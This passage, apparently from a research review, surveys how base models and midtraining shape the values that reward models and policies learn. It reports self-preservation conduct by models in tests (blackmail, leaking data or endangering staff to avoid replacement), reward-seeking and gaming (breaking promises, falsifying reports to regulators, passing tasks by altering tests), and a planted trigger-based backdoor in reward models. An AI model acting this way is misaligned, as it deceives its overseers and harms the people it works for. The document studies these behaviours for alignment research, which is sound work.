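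In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap still between them. The final gap depended much more on the amount of data than on its source, and closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

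Because the gap can close with more data, the preference pairs must have contained weak, indirect evidence about how to rank agency words against communion words, perhaps in the tone of the answers that raters chose. If the pairs had no bearing on that ranking, adding more from the same source would not consistently bring the two reward models closer together. The two kinds of words were therefore nearly tied, so the base model dominates while data are scarce and gradually loses influence as data are added.

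Two exceptions make 100,000 pairs a poor rule of thumb. Reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than those based on Gemma. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. After training on 106,000 pairs, the Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others.

The second exception is a pair of reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork. The two still differed strikingly. Their training method is designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings, so the result cannot show that 632,000 pairs would be too few for an ordinary reward model. The same method produced the two models that gave their top scores to "LOVE" and "freedom", so the best-known example of the effect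 may also be unusually strong.

The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every weight on the same data might have overwritten more of the base model. The runs also used fixed random seeds, which makes them reproducible but doesn't show how much the gap would vary by chance.

### What one-word answers can show

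Reward models learn from raters' comparisons of whole replies, so a single word is out of distribution for them, and some of the results look like artifacts. For example, the rare word "sonder" scored well both as an answer for the best thing ever and as an answer for the worst.

The 54 prompts are also less varied than their number suggests. Christian and colleagues built them by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for one word, with a positive and a negative version of each. Results across these prompts show that the finding does not depend on exact wording, but every prompt asks what is best or worst. None has the reward model score advice to someone choosing between a promotion abroad and staying near an ill parent, where agency and communion would lead to different answers.

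Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond single words. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm developed for attacks on language models to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and the same qualitative patterns appeared. However, these optimized strings are no more like ordinary replies than single words are.

Malik and colleagues had reward models with different base models rank full replies from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank the output of their own base model, or of its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small, but it remained when the researchers grouped the reward models by the preference data used to train them. Differences in the quality of the replies cannot explain it, because the reward models scored the same replies. The result shows that the base model affects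 how a reward model scores realistic text, though the preference could be for style and unrelated to values.

### Differences between random seeds

Reward models with the same architecture and labels can still have different preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and which part of the pretraining data the model saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

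The reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on summaries of online posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, so fine-tuning had not erased the differences between the runs.

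Machine-learning researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where several models perform about equally well on a test but differ in their internal workings or in individual decisions. With reward models, this means that replacing one with another could change which answers training rewards, and a developer couldn't tell from their accuracy.

Christian and colleagues argue that their results go beyond ordinary multiplicity. Changing the seed produces differences in no particular direction, whereas Llama and Gemma differ in the same way across model sizes and minor versions. The choice of model family is therefore a more predictable tie-breaker than the seed. But only someone who has measured its effect can predict it, and nobody chose Llama to get a reward model that leans toward agency.

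Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether combining five reward models would cancel out their individual errors. Combining models pretrained with different random seeds worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. But combining the scores could not remove errors that all five models shared. Policies trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

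### Political lean from training on facts

In an earlier experiment, reward models showed a value-laden preference that their training data did not appear to contain. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of questions and facts and started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining data. They compared the reward models' scores for 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

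In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean usually grew with model size. Before training, the researchers had removed the political content they found, which made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. To test whether superficial wording caused the lean, they trained a simple model on short word sequences alone. It reproduced the lean for one dataset, which language models had generated, but not for the other three.

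Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labor unions, and right-leaning ones scored higher on taxation. Some of this could reflect truth more than politics, since a left-leaning statement about climate may also be closer to the scientific consensus, but that explanation works less well for unions. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause, but suggested that the models might have learned in pretraining which issues are politicized.

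The later findings on Llama and Gemma make pretraining a more plausible source, but they do not prove it. Every reward model that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts started from Pythia. Without a second model family trained on the same facts, their experiment cannot separate the base model's influence from that of the datasets.

### Testing reward models on true ties

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 comes closest to a direct test of how reward models treat equally good answers. It has 102 questions, each with several correct answers. Malik and colleagues based the score partly on the margins between answers, to favor reward models that would push a policy harder toward correct answers in general than toward any particular one.

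They also trained reward models from different base models on the same combined set of preference data. The table gives the Ties score of the best reward model from each base model.

| Base model | Ties score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on demonstrations | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretraining only | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 87.6 |

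The first three come from the same pretrained network, so pretraining cannot explain the 22-point gap between them. What developers did to the language model between pretraining and reward training also had a large effect. Preference data mattered too. The reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored only 62.4 when trained on one half of the combined data and 56.0 when trained on the other. These differences are much larger than the few points that chance might produce with 102 prompts.

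The test measures how strongly a reward model distinguishes between correct answers, but not which of them it favors. Two reward models could both get full marks even if one always scored "red" highest and the other "green". A developer would therefore learn little from the score about whether a reward model had inherited a preference for freedom over love from its base model.

Newer results vary widely. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports Ties scores of 5.5 and 6.1 for ordinary reward models built on the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Models trained with three alternative methods scored between 4.1 and 12.5. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the models strongly preferred one correct answer, because small models may also have ranked wrong answers above correct ones.

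Some recent studies skip or change the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties questions because they do not fit its evaluation method. *VERA* (2026) has language models pick an answer instead of scoring each one, so its results do not include the margins and are not comparable with published scores. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several candidates the same rating. Such coarse ratings leave more answers exactly tied, and the training algorithm then determines the choice among them.

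### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model's leanings affect users only if they reach the policy. In theory they do, through the same odds formula that governs near-ties. Suppose the reference model gives an answer that appeals to independence twice as often as one that appeals to family. If a reward model from the same base scores the first answer 0.1 points higher and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. The base model thus influences the result through both the reference probabilities and the reward. Christian and colleagues similarly write that regularization explains only half of the problem.

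How much of the reward model's error reaches the policy in practice is less certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same equations to another source of reward error and concludes that its size in real systems still has to be measured. The result depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on $\beta$, since multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore produce quite different policies.

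*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports how much of a deliberately planted bias passed from reward models into the policies trained with them. The reward models had learned to give a particular kind of response extra reward when a trigger document was present. The bonus was 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the trained policies shifted by only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17 to 23 percent as much. The paper attributes the reduction to the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty or longer training might have let more of the bias through. A bias that the policy's own base model shares could also pass through more easily than this planted, conditional one.

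Malik and colleagues found that the base model of a reward model can change what a policy learns even when the preference data stay the same. They used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests before this stage. The average rose to 60.4 with a reward model built from Tülu itself, but only to 54.5 with one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both reward models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

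The Llama-based reward model still scored higher on RewardBench 2 and was better at picking the best of 16 answers. Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model from the same lineage as the policy. This advice has a drawback for the kind of bias that Christian and colleagues describe, because when the two models share a lineage, the base model's leanings enter through both the policy and the reward model.

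Eisenstein and colleagues had seen a related effect in reinforcement learning with T5 models. As training progressed, the policy became tuned to the particular reward model that scored it, and its answers received increasingly different scores from other reward models trained on the same labels. The scores differed most when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The policy thus picked up the reward models' quirks, at least in summarization.

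None of these experiments measures whether a policy becomes more inclined toward agency or communion. The 2026 study of Llama and Gemma did not train policies on its reward models. A direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one on a Llama-based reward model and the other on a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same labels, and compare the advice they give.

The closest evidence on values concerns the policy's own base model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used short scenes that psychologists had written to study politeness. In one scene, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to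 being informative, to being kind and to how the speaker would come across.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on two preference datasets with two algorithms, DPO and PPO, for eight combinations in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasizes harmlessness moved both models toward kindness, and the other moved both toward information, but neither made the models converge. Throughout training, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did and less to how the speaker would come across.

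The estimate of how the speaker wants to balance appearing honest and appearing kind did converge. On its scale, 1 is entirely informative. Under PPO, both models ended near 0.7 with either dataset. Under DPO, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama stayed lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, while DPO uses none, so the shared reward model may have moved the policies toward the same balance. ArmoRM is based on Llama 3, and Murthy and colleagues did not try a second reward model, so their results cannot show whether the 0.7 came from ArmoRM's labels or from its base.

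## Demonstrations that fit more than one value

A demonstration records what a good assistant wrote, but several different motives could have produced the same words. Fine-tuning makes those words more likely without distinguishing between the motives. The motives lead to different behavior only outside the training distribution, as the mouse's two rules did when researchers moved the cheese. One way to find out what breaks the tie is to keep the demonstrations fixed and change what the model learned beforehand.

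### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A person could hold these preferences because they value affordability, favor American culture, or simply like those cheeses.

The two copies differed only in their midtraining. The researchers wrote two model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave and why. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by attachment to America. The researchers then generated a varied set of documents about each spec and trained one copy on each set. After the identical fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred affordable items in areas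 such as art, transportation and fashion. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Documents about a pro-American assistant might make a model pro-American even if it never saw the cheese transcripts, so the researchers gave other midtrained copies general instruction training without the cheese preferences as a control. On average over four training runs, these copies expressed the intended values less often in the new areas than copies trained on both the documents and the transcripts. The transcripts therefore added to the documents' effect, even though the transcripts mentioned neither prices in other markets nor politics.

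Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and measured this added effect directly. Let $T$ be how often a model expresses a value, and mark whether it had the midtraining documents ($M$) and the cheese demonstrations ($C$). The quantity of interest is

$$\big[T(M, C) - T(\text{no } M, C)\big] - \big[T(M, \text{no } C) - T(\text{no } M, \text{no } C)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that also saw the demonstrations, and the second is their effect on models that did not. If the documents raised pro-American answers by 30 points with the demonstrations and by 20 points without them, the result would be 10 points. A result of zero would mean that the documents shifted the model's values equally in both cases, and so did not change what the model learned from the cheese data.

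| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **0.160** |
| Gemma | **0.115** | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **0.199** | 0.010 |
| Granite | **0.084** | **0.062** |

The six results in bold are clearly above zero. Gemma's result for America is borderline, and the other five could be due to chance. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse.

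In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, copies trained on the pro-America documents gave more pro-American answers without the cheese demonstrations than with them. OLMo's result can still be positive because the demonstrations reduced pro-American answers even more in the copy that was not trained on the documents.

Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the data, ran each condition once and always took the model's most probable answer, so some of the inconsistency may come from their setup. Their results still suggest that midtraining documents often shift a model's values by themselves, and that the documents influence what some models, but not all, then learn from the demonstrations.

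### A test with harmful actions

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, with no tools and no threat for the model to discover.

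The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model took a harmful action, first as Li and colleagues reported it and then as Baines and colleagues measured it on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68, then 67 | 54, then 51 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48, then 48 | 14, then 14 |
| Spec documents, then the same demonstrations | 5, then 3 | 7, then 11 |

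Neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone came close to the result of using both. The chat demonstrations fit both "give principled answers in conversation" and "act on these principles everywhere", and the documents seem to have made the model more likely to learn the broader rule.

The advantage depends on how many demonstrations a developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a comparable rate of harmful actions. Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many, compared with a baseline of demonstrations that included reasoning. With enough of these demonstrations, the baseline caught up. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Christian and colleagues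 saw a similar pattern in reward models, where the base model had the most influence when preference data were scarce.

A rule can also leave its purpose unclear. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third expanded them into many subrules, matching the second in length. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. In Qwen3-32B the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions overall, but subrules did less to prevent this misreading.

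### Stress tests

In the dispatcher experiment, a few conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and the change was hard to notice. In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model described and endorsed the charter about as often whether or not it had seen the conflicting examples. The model that had seen them behaved differently only when it had to choose, and it abandoned the charter more often as following it became more expensive.

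Baines and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the email agent, replacing some of the good demonstrations with answers that another model had written to violate the spec. With 2 percent bad examples, harmful actions by the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6 to 31 percent. Without midtraining, the rate was 65 percent. At 20 percent bad examples, the midtrained model returned to its starting rate of 67 percent. Qwen3-32B changed more gradually and returned to its starting rate only when 80 percent of the examples were bad. The documents gave some protection here, more than in the dispatcher experiment.

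In another test, the researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, so "follow these five" and "follow all seven" fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Midtraining on the whole charter raised adherence to the two missing rules from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Some of the midtraining documents showed dispatchers applying the two rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of equal length. This is discouraging for developers who hope to use documents to teach behavior that nobody can demonstrate.

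In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, "Python 4", fine-tuning on four of the language's rules made models less likely to use four others that they had read about in midtraining. In the largest model, use of the other four fell from about 75 to 50 percent. This may be because an assistant that knows a feature would sometimes use it, so hundreds of programs without the feature are weak evidence that the assistant avoids it. If so, using only the four demonstrated rules fits the data slightly better than using all eight, and the two behaviors are not quite tied.

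The training method matters too. After supervised fine-tuning of Gemma 4 26B on ambiguous dispatcher examples, the charter-trained model chose the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the models came to favor profit by a small majority. When the model could reason first, it often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then picked the profitable option.

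Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. Another possibility is that profit is easier to compute. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while applying the charter requires several tests in a fixed order. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces correct answers during sampling, so the model could come to favor an easier route to the same answer over a harder one, much as Dymetman's restricted model settled on answers it could easily represent.

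### What happens after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles commercial training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that faced a dilemma and behaved well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and left a third copy out of this stage. All three copies then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

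On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The differences mostly disappeared in other settings. The two midtrained copies scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the copy trained on documents about well-behaved systems did better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the copy trained on documents about misbehaving systems did better. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

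Both midtrained copies did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behavior from later training. If so, the subject of the documents mattered more than the behavior they depicted.

This result conflicts less with the cheese experiment than it appears to. Li and colleagues followed their documents with demonstrations of the values, and the documents affected how broadly those values generalized. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers to technical problems, so it contained no demonstrations of values that the documents could help the model interpret. OpenAI's documents were also stories and reports about many fictional systems, whereas a model spec describes the principles of one assistant. OpenAI's experiment is therefore stronger evidence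 about whether the effects of midtraining last by themselves than about whether midtraining can break a tie between motives. However, the dispatcher experiment did include such a tie, and the effect was also weak after reinforcement learning.

### Demonstrations with reasons

Developers can also put the motive into the demonstration itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22 percent of cases. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and kept only those in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Fine-tuning the model on these transcripts reduced misbehavior only to 15 percent.

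They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions telling the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again did nothing wrong, but it explained why more often. Training on transcripts generated with the best version of these instructions reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

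In many of the original transcripts, the assistant did its work without taking the opportunity to misbehave. Such a transcript is equally consistent with an assistant that has considered blackmail and rejects it and with one that never thought of it. Written reasons for rejecting blackmail distinguish the two, because only the first assistant would write them. With these reasons included, the training data break the tie, and the value the model learns depends less on the pretraining prior. The rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the reasons.

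An even smaller dataset of 3 million tokens also worked. It consisted of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant had no tools and faced no temptation itself. Claude reviewed each answer against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to match. This final rewriting step reduced the misbehavior rate from 19 percent to about 1 percent.

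Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which left open how the model should behave as an agent. They believe the model treated the test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories did not target blackmail.

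Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the benefit of these documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The environments that Kutasov and colleagues used rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded technical skill. This difference in reward may explain the different results, but no experiment has yet tested that by applying both kinds of reinforcement learning to the same midtrained model.

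Training a model directly on a scenario that tempts it to misbehave can also fix its behavior in that scenario and little else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial versions of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The training data fit both "do not blackmail people in scenarios like this" and "behave ethically", and the model apparently learned something closer to the first.

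### Why a broad rule can beat a narrow one

A model sometimes learns a broad rule when developers would much prefer a narrow one. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) cites the best-known example, in which a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code went on to endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. The narrow rule "write insecure code" would have fit the training data just as well.

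A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise a model's score for harmful medical advice by 4 points. The network has a general feature with a strength of 2 that is active for advice of any kind, and a medical feature with a strength of 0.5 that is active only for medical advice. If training puts weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on them, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_{\text{medical}} = 2 w_1 + 0.5 w_2, \qquad \Delta s_{\text{financial}} = 2 w_1$$

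Gradient descent that starts from zero changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so it reaches the required 4 points with $w_1 \approx 1.88$ and $w_2 \approx 0.47$. The score for harmful financial advice then rises by about 3.8 points, although no training example concerned money. A purely medical solution, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 8$, also exists, but it requires a weight change about four times as large.

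Both solutions fit the medical data perfectly. Training reaches the broad one because it is closer to the starting weights, and it is closer because pretraining made the general feature strong. Adding examples of good financial advice would break the tie, since any weight on the general feature would then increase the training loss. Real networks are far from linear, so the calculation illustrates an inductive bias but cannot predict its size.

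Experiments on real models are consistent with this account. According to Askin and colleagues, earlier work on the internal workings of such models found that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more easily toward general misalignment than toward bad behavior in one area. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 training schedules on one combination of model and dataset, looking for one that would avoid this problem. They report that none fit the training data at least as well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere.

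If limits on the size of the change favor the broad solution, loosening them should eventually make the model less broadly misaligned. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a FAR.AI article, tests this by varying the rank of low-rank adaptation, which determines how complex a change training can make to the network. Average misalignment started low, peaked at ranks of around 50 and then fell. The evidence is weak, because only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned and two questions accounted for most of the effect.

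Broad misalignment can be uneven. Askin and colleagues built a dataset with three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one topic-task combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more easily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. A model trained to be a harmful tutor in one subject became a harmful tutor in others, but often wrote acceptable critiques. Training on harmful advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

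### Changing what a model learned in pretraining

To test the influence of pretraining, Askin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence. The researchers arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They first trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one topic, and measured how far the change spread to other topics.

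On the hardest task, how much misalignment spread to other topics depended on pretraining. About 7 percent of answers in other topics became misaligned when misaligned answers made up 32.5 percent of the pretraining data, and about 15 percent did when they made up all of it. The spread also rose from 20 to 37 percent of the misalignment in the fine-tuned topic, so a larger change in that topic doesn't fully explain the increase. On the easiest task, pretraining made almost no difference, and the spread stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

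The fine-tuning examples fit "switch answers in this topic" and "switch answers everywhere" equally well. Pretraining helped determine which rule the model learned, at least for a task it had not learned well. In a comparison of only six tasks, misalignment generally spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well, possibly because it used the same computation for them in every topic.

The two answers had no moral content, so a behavior can spread broadly without the model having any concept of a villain, though a real model may have one. Askin and colleagues cite other studies that link emergent misalignment to internal features resembling a persona. Such a feature would be strong and general, like the one in the medical example.

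Good behavior also spread. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any combination of topic and task reduced its misalignment nearly to zero. Askin and colleagues suggest that good behavior may have returned so easily because these models had already received extensive safety training. If they are right, a model's earlier training can favor the rule that its developers want.

### Harmless text from a misaligned model

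Some demonstrations look neutral to a reader but still change a model's values. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Askin and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher.

In the researchers' own experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the teacher models gave misaligned answers 83 percent of the time on average. The researchers had the teachers answer varied, benign questions and removed any harmful answers. Students fine-tuned on the remaining text gave misaligned answers 58 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for the original model. When the teachers answered mathematics problems instead, the students gave misaligned answers 26 percent of the time.

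A person who read the filtered answers could not tell whether the teacher was aligned, but the two possibilities are not tied for the training algorithm, because the teacher's word choices differ slightly from those of an aligned model. A student that started from the same network can match those choices best by becoming more like the teacher.

The researchers confirmed the teacher's role by varying the teacher and the text separately. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, on text that could come from another model. When the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, a Qwen3-14B student gave misaligned answers about 52 percent of the time across four tests, whether the text came from that teacher or from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, the rate was 13 to 16 percent on the same two sets of text. A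 developer who checks only the content of demonstrations could therefore conclude that they favor no particular value when training on them does.

### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning leaves motives tied just as demonstrations do. If a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that tries to do what they want and a model that tries to satisfy the grader earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Developers could break the tie in the mouse's maze by moving the cheese during training, but varying the situations may not work here, because a competent reward-seeker will do whatever earns reward in each one.

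The researchers instead changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward one coding style and users prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because, if the documents covered only the grader, a model might adopt the grader's favorite style because it inferred that users would like it too.

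For a style $f$, let $R_1$ be how often the model uses it when the grader favors it and users do not, and $R_2$ how often when users favor it and the grader does not. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta_f = \log \frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \log \frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used three neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. To check the method, they trained models to please one known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started from a model that already favored graders.

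They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

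The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

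Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. An honest answer from the late checkpoint might therefore depend on the model expecting a grader to reward honesty.

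This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Even when a model could recall the documents, they did not always influence its behavior. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

It is less clear that the trend results from tie-breaking. Graders make mistakes, and when they do, a model that follows the grader gets more reward than one that follows the developers' wishes, so the reward itself favors reward-seeking. The researchers saw a clear example in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks it could pass by altering the tests. On one coding style, its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the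 original model. For Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the shift from 2 to 15 points. The o3 run may have included both such errors and true ties, and the measurements cannot separate them.

Reward-seeking could spread even if graders made no mistakes. A habit that works in only one training environment is reinforced only there, while a strategy such as "find out what the grader wants" can be reinforced in every environment. Such a strategy would have the same advantage as the general feature in the medical example. *Physics of RL*, an online post, explores this idea with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very improbable, if the training environments are diverse enough.

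Other motives would share this advantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several such motives, including seeking reward over a whole training episode and seeking the return credited to each action, and argues that reward-seeking is not special among them. The contrastive test cannot distinguish between all the motives that lead a model to side with the grader. For example, it would give the same result for a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval only to avoid modification. Those two models would behave differently once no grader could affect them.

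## Whether leftover dispositions are values and whether their spread can be predicted

Some of the models described above came to favor affordable goods or the wishes of a grader, although their training examples did not require it. Whether this should worry anyone depends on a longer argument with five premises:

1. Training often leaves choices tied even when the options express different values.
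2. Whatever breaks these ties gives the model stable dispositions that deserve to be called values.
3. These dispositions also affect behavior outside the tied choices.
4. Developers cannot foresee how they will do so.
5. Some of the effects matter.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33 percent.

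### How often training leaves values tied

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Value Drifts* that common preference datasets contain little information about contested values. They had GPT-4o classify answers on topics such as immigration as supportive, opposed or neutral. In UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, most chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, and only slightly in stance. A model that supports immigration and one that opposes it would therefore fit the labels about equally well, as long as both wrote in the preferred style.

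The researchers then tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training, using 550 questions on 11 topics. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had the largest effect. One demonstration dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, and 72 percent of the sampled answers on these topics were neutral. Training a Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral.

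Preference training on UltraFeedback came next. The table shows how many percentage points each of three algorithms moved the models' stances. SimPO is related to DPO but uses no reference model.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
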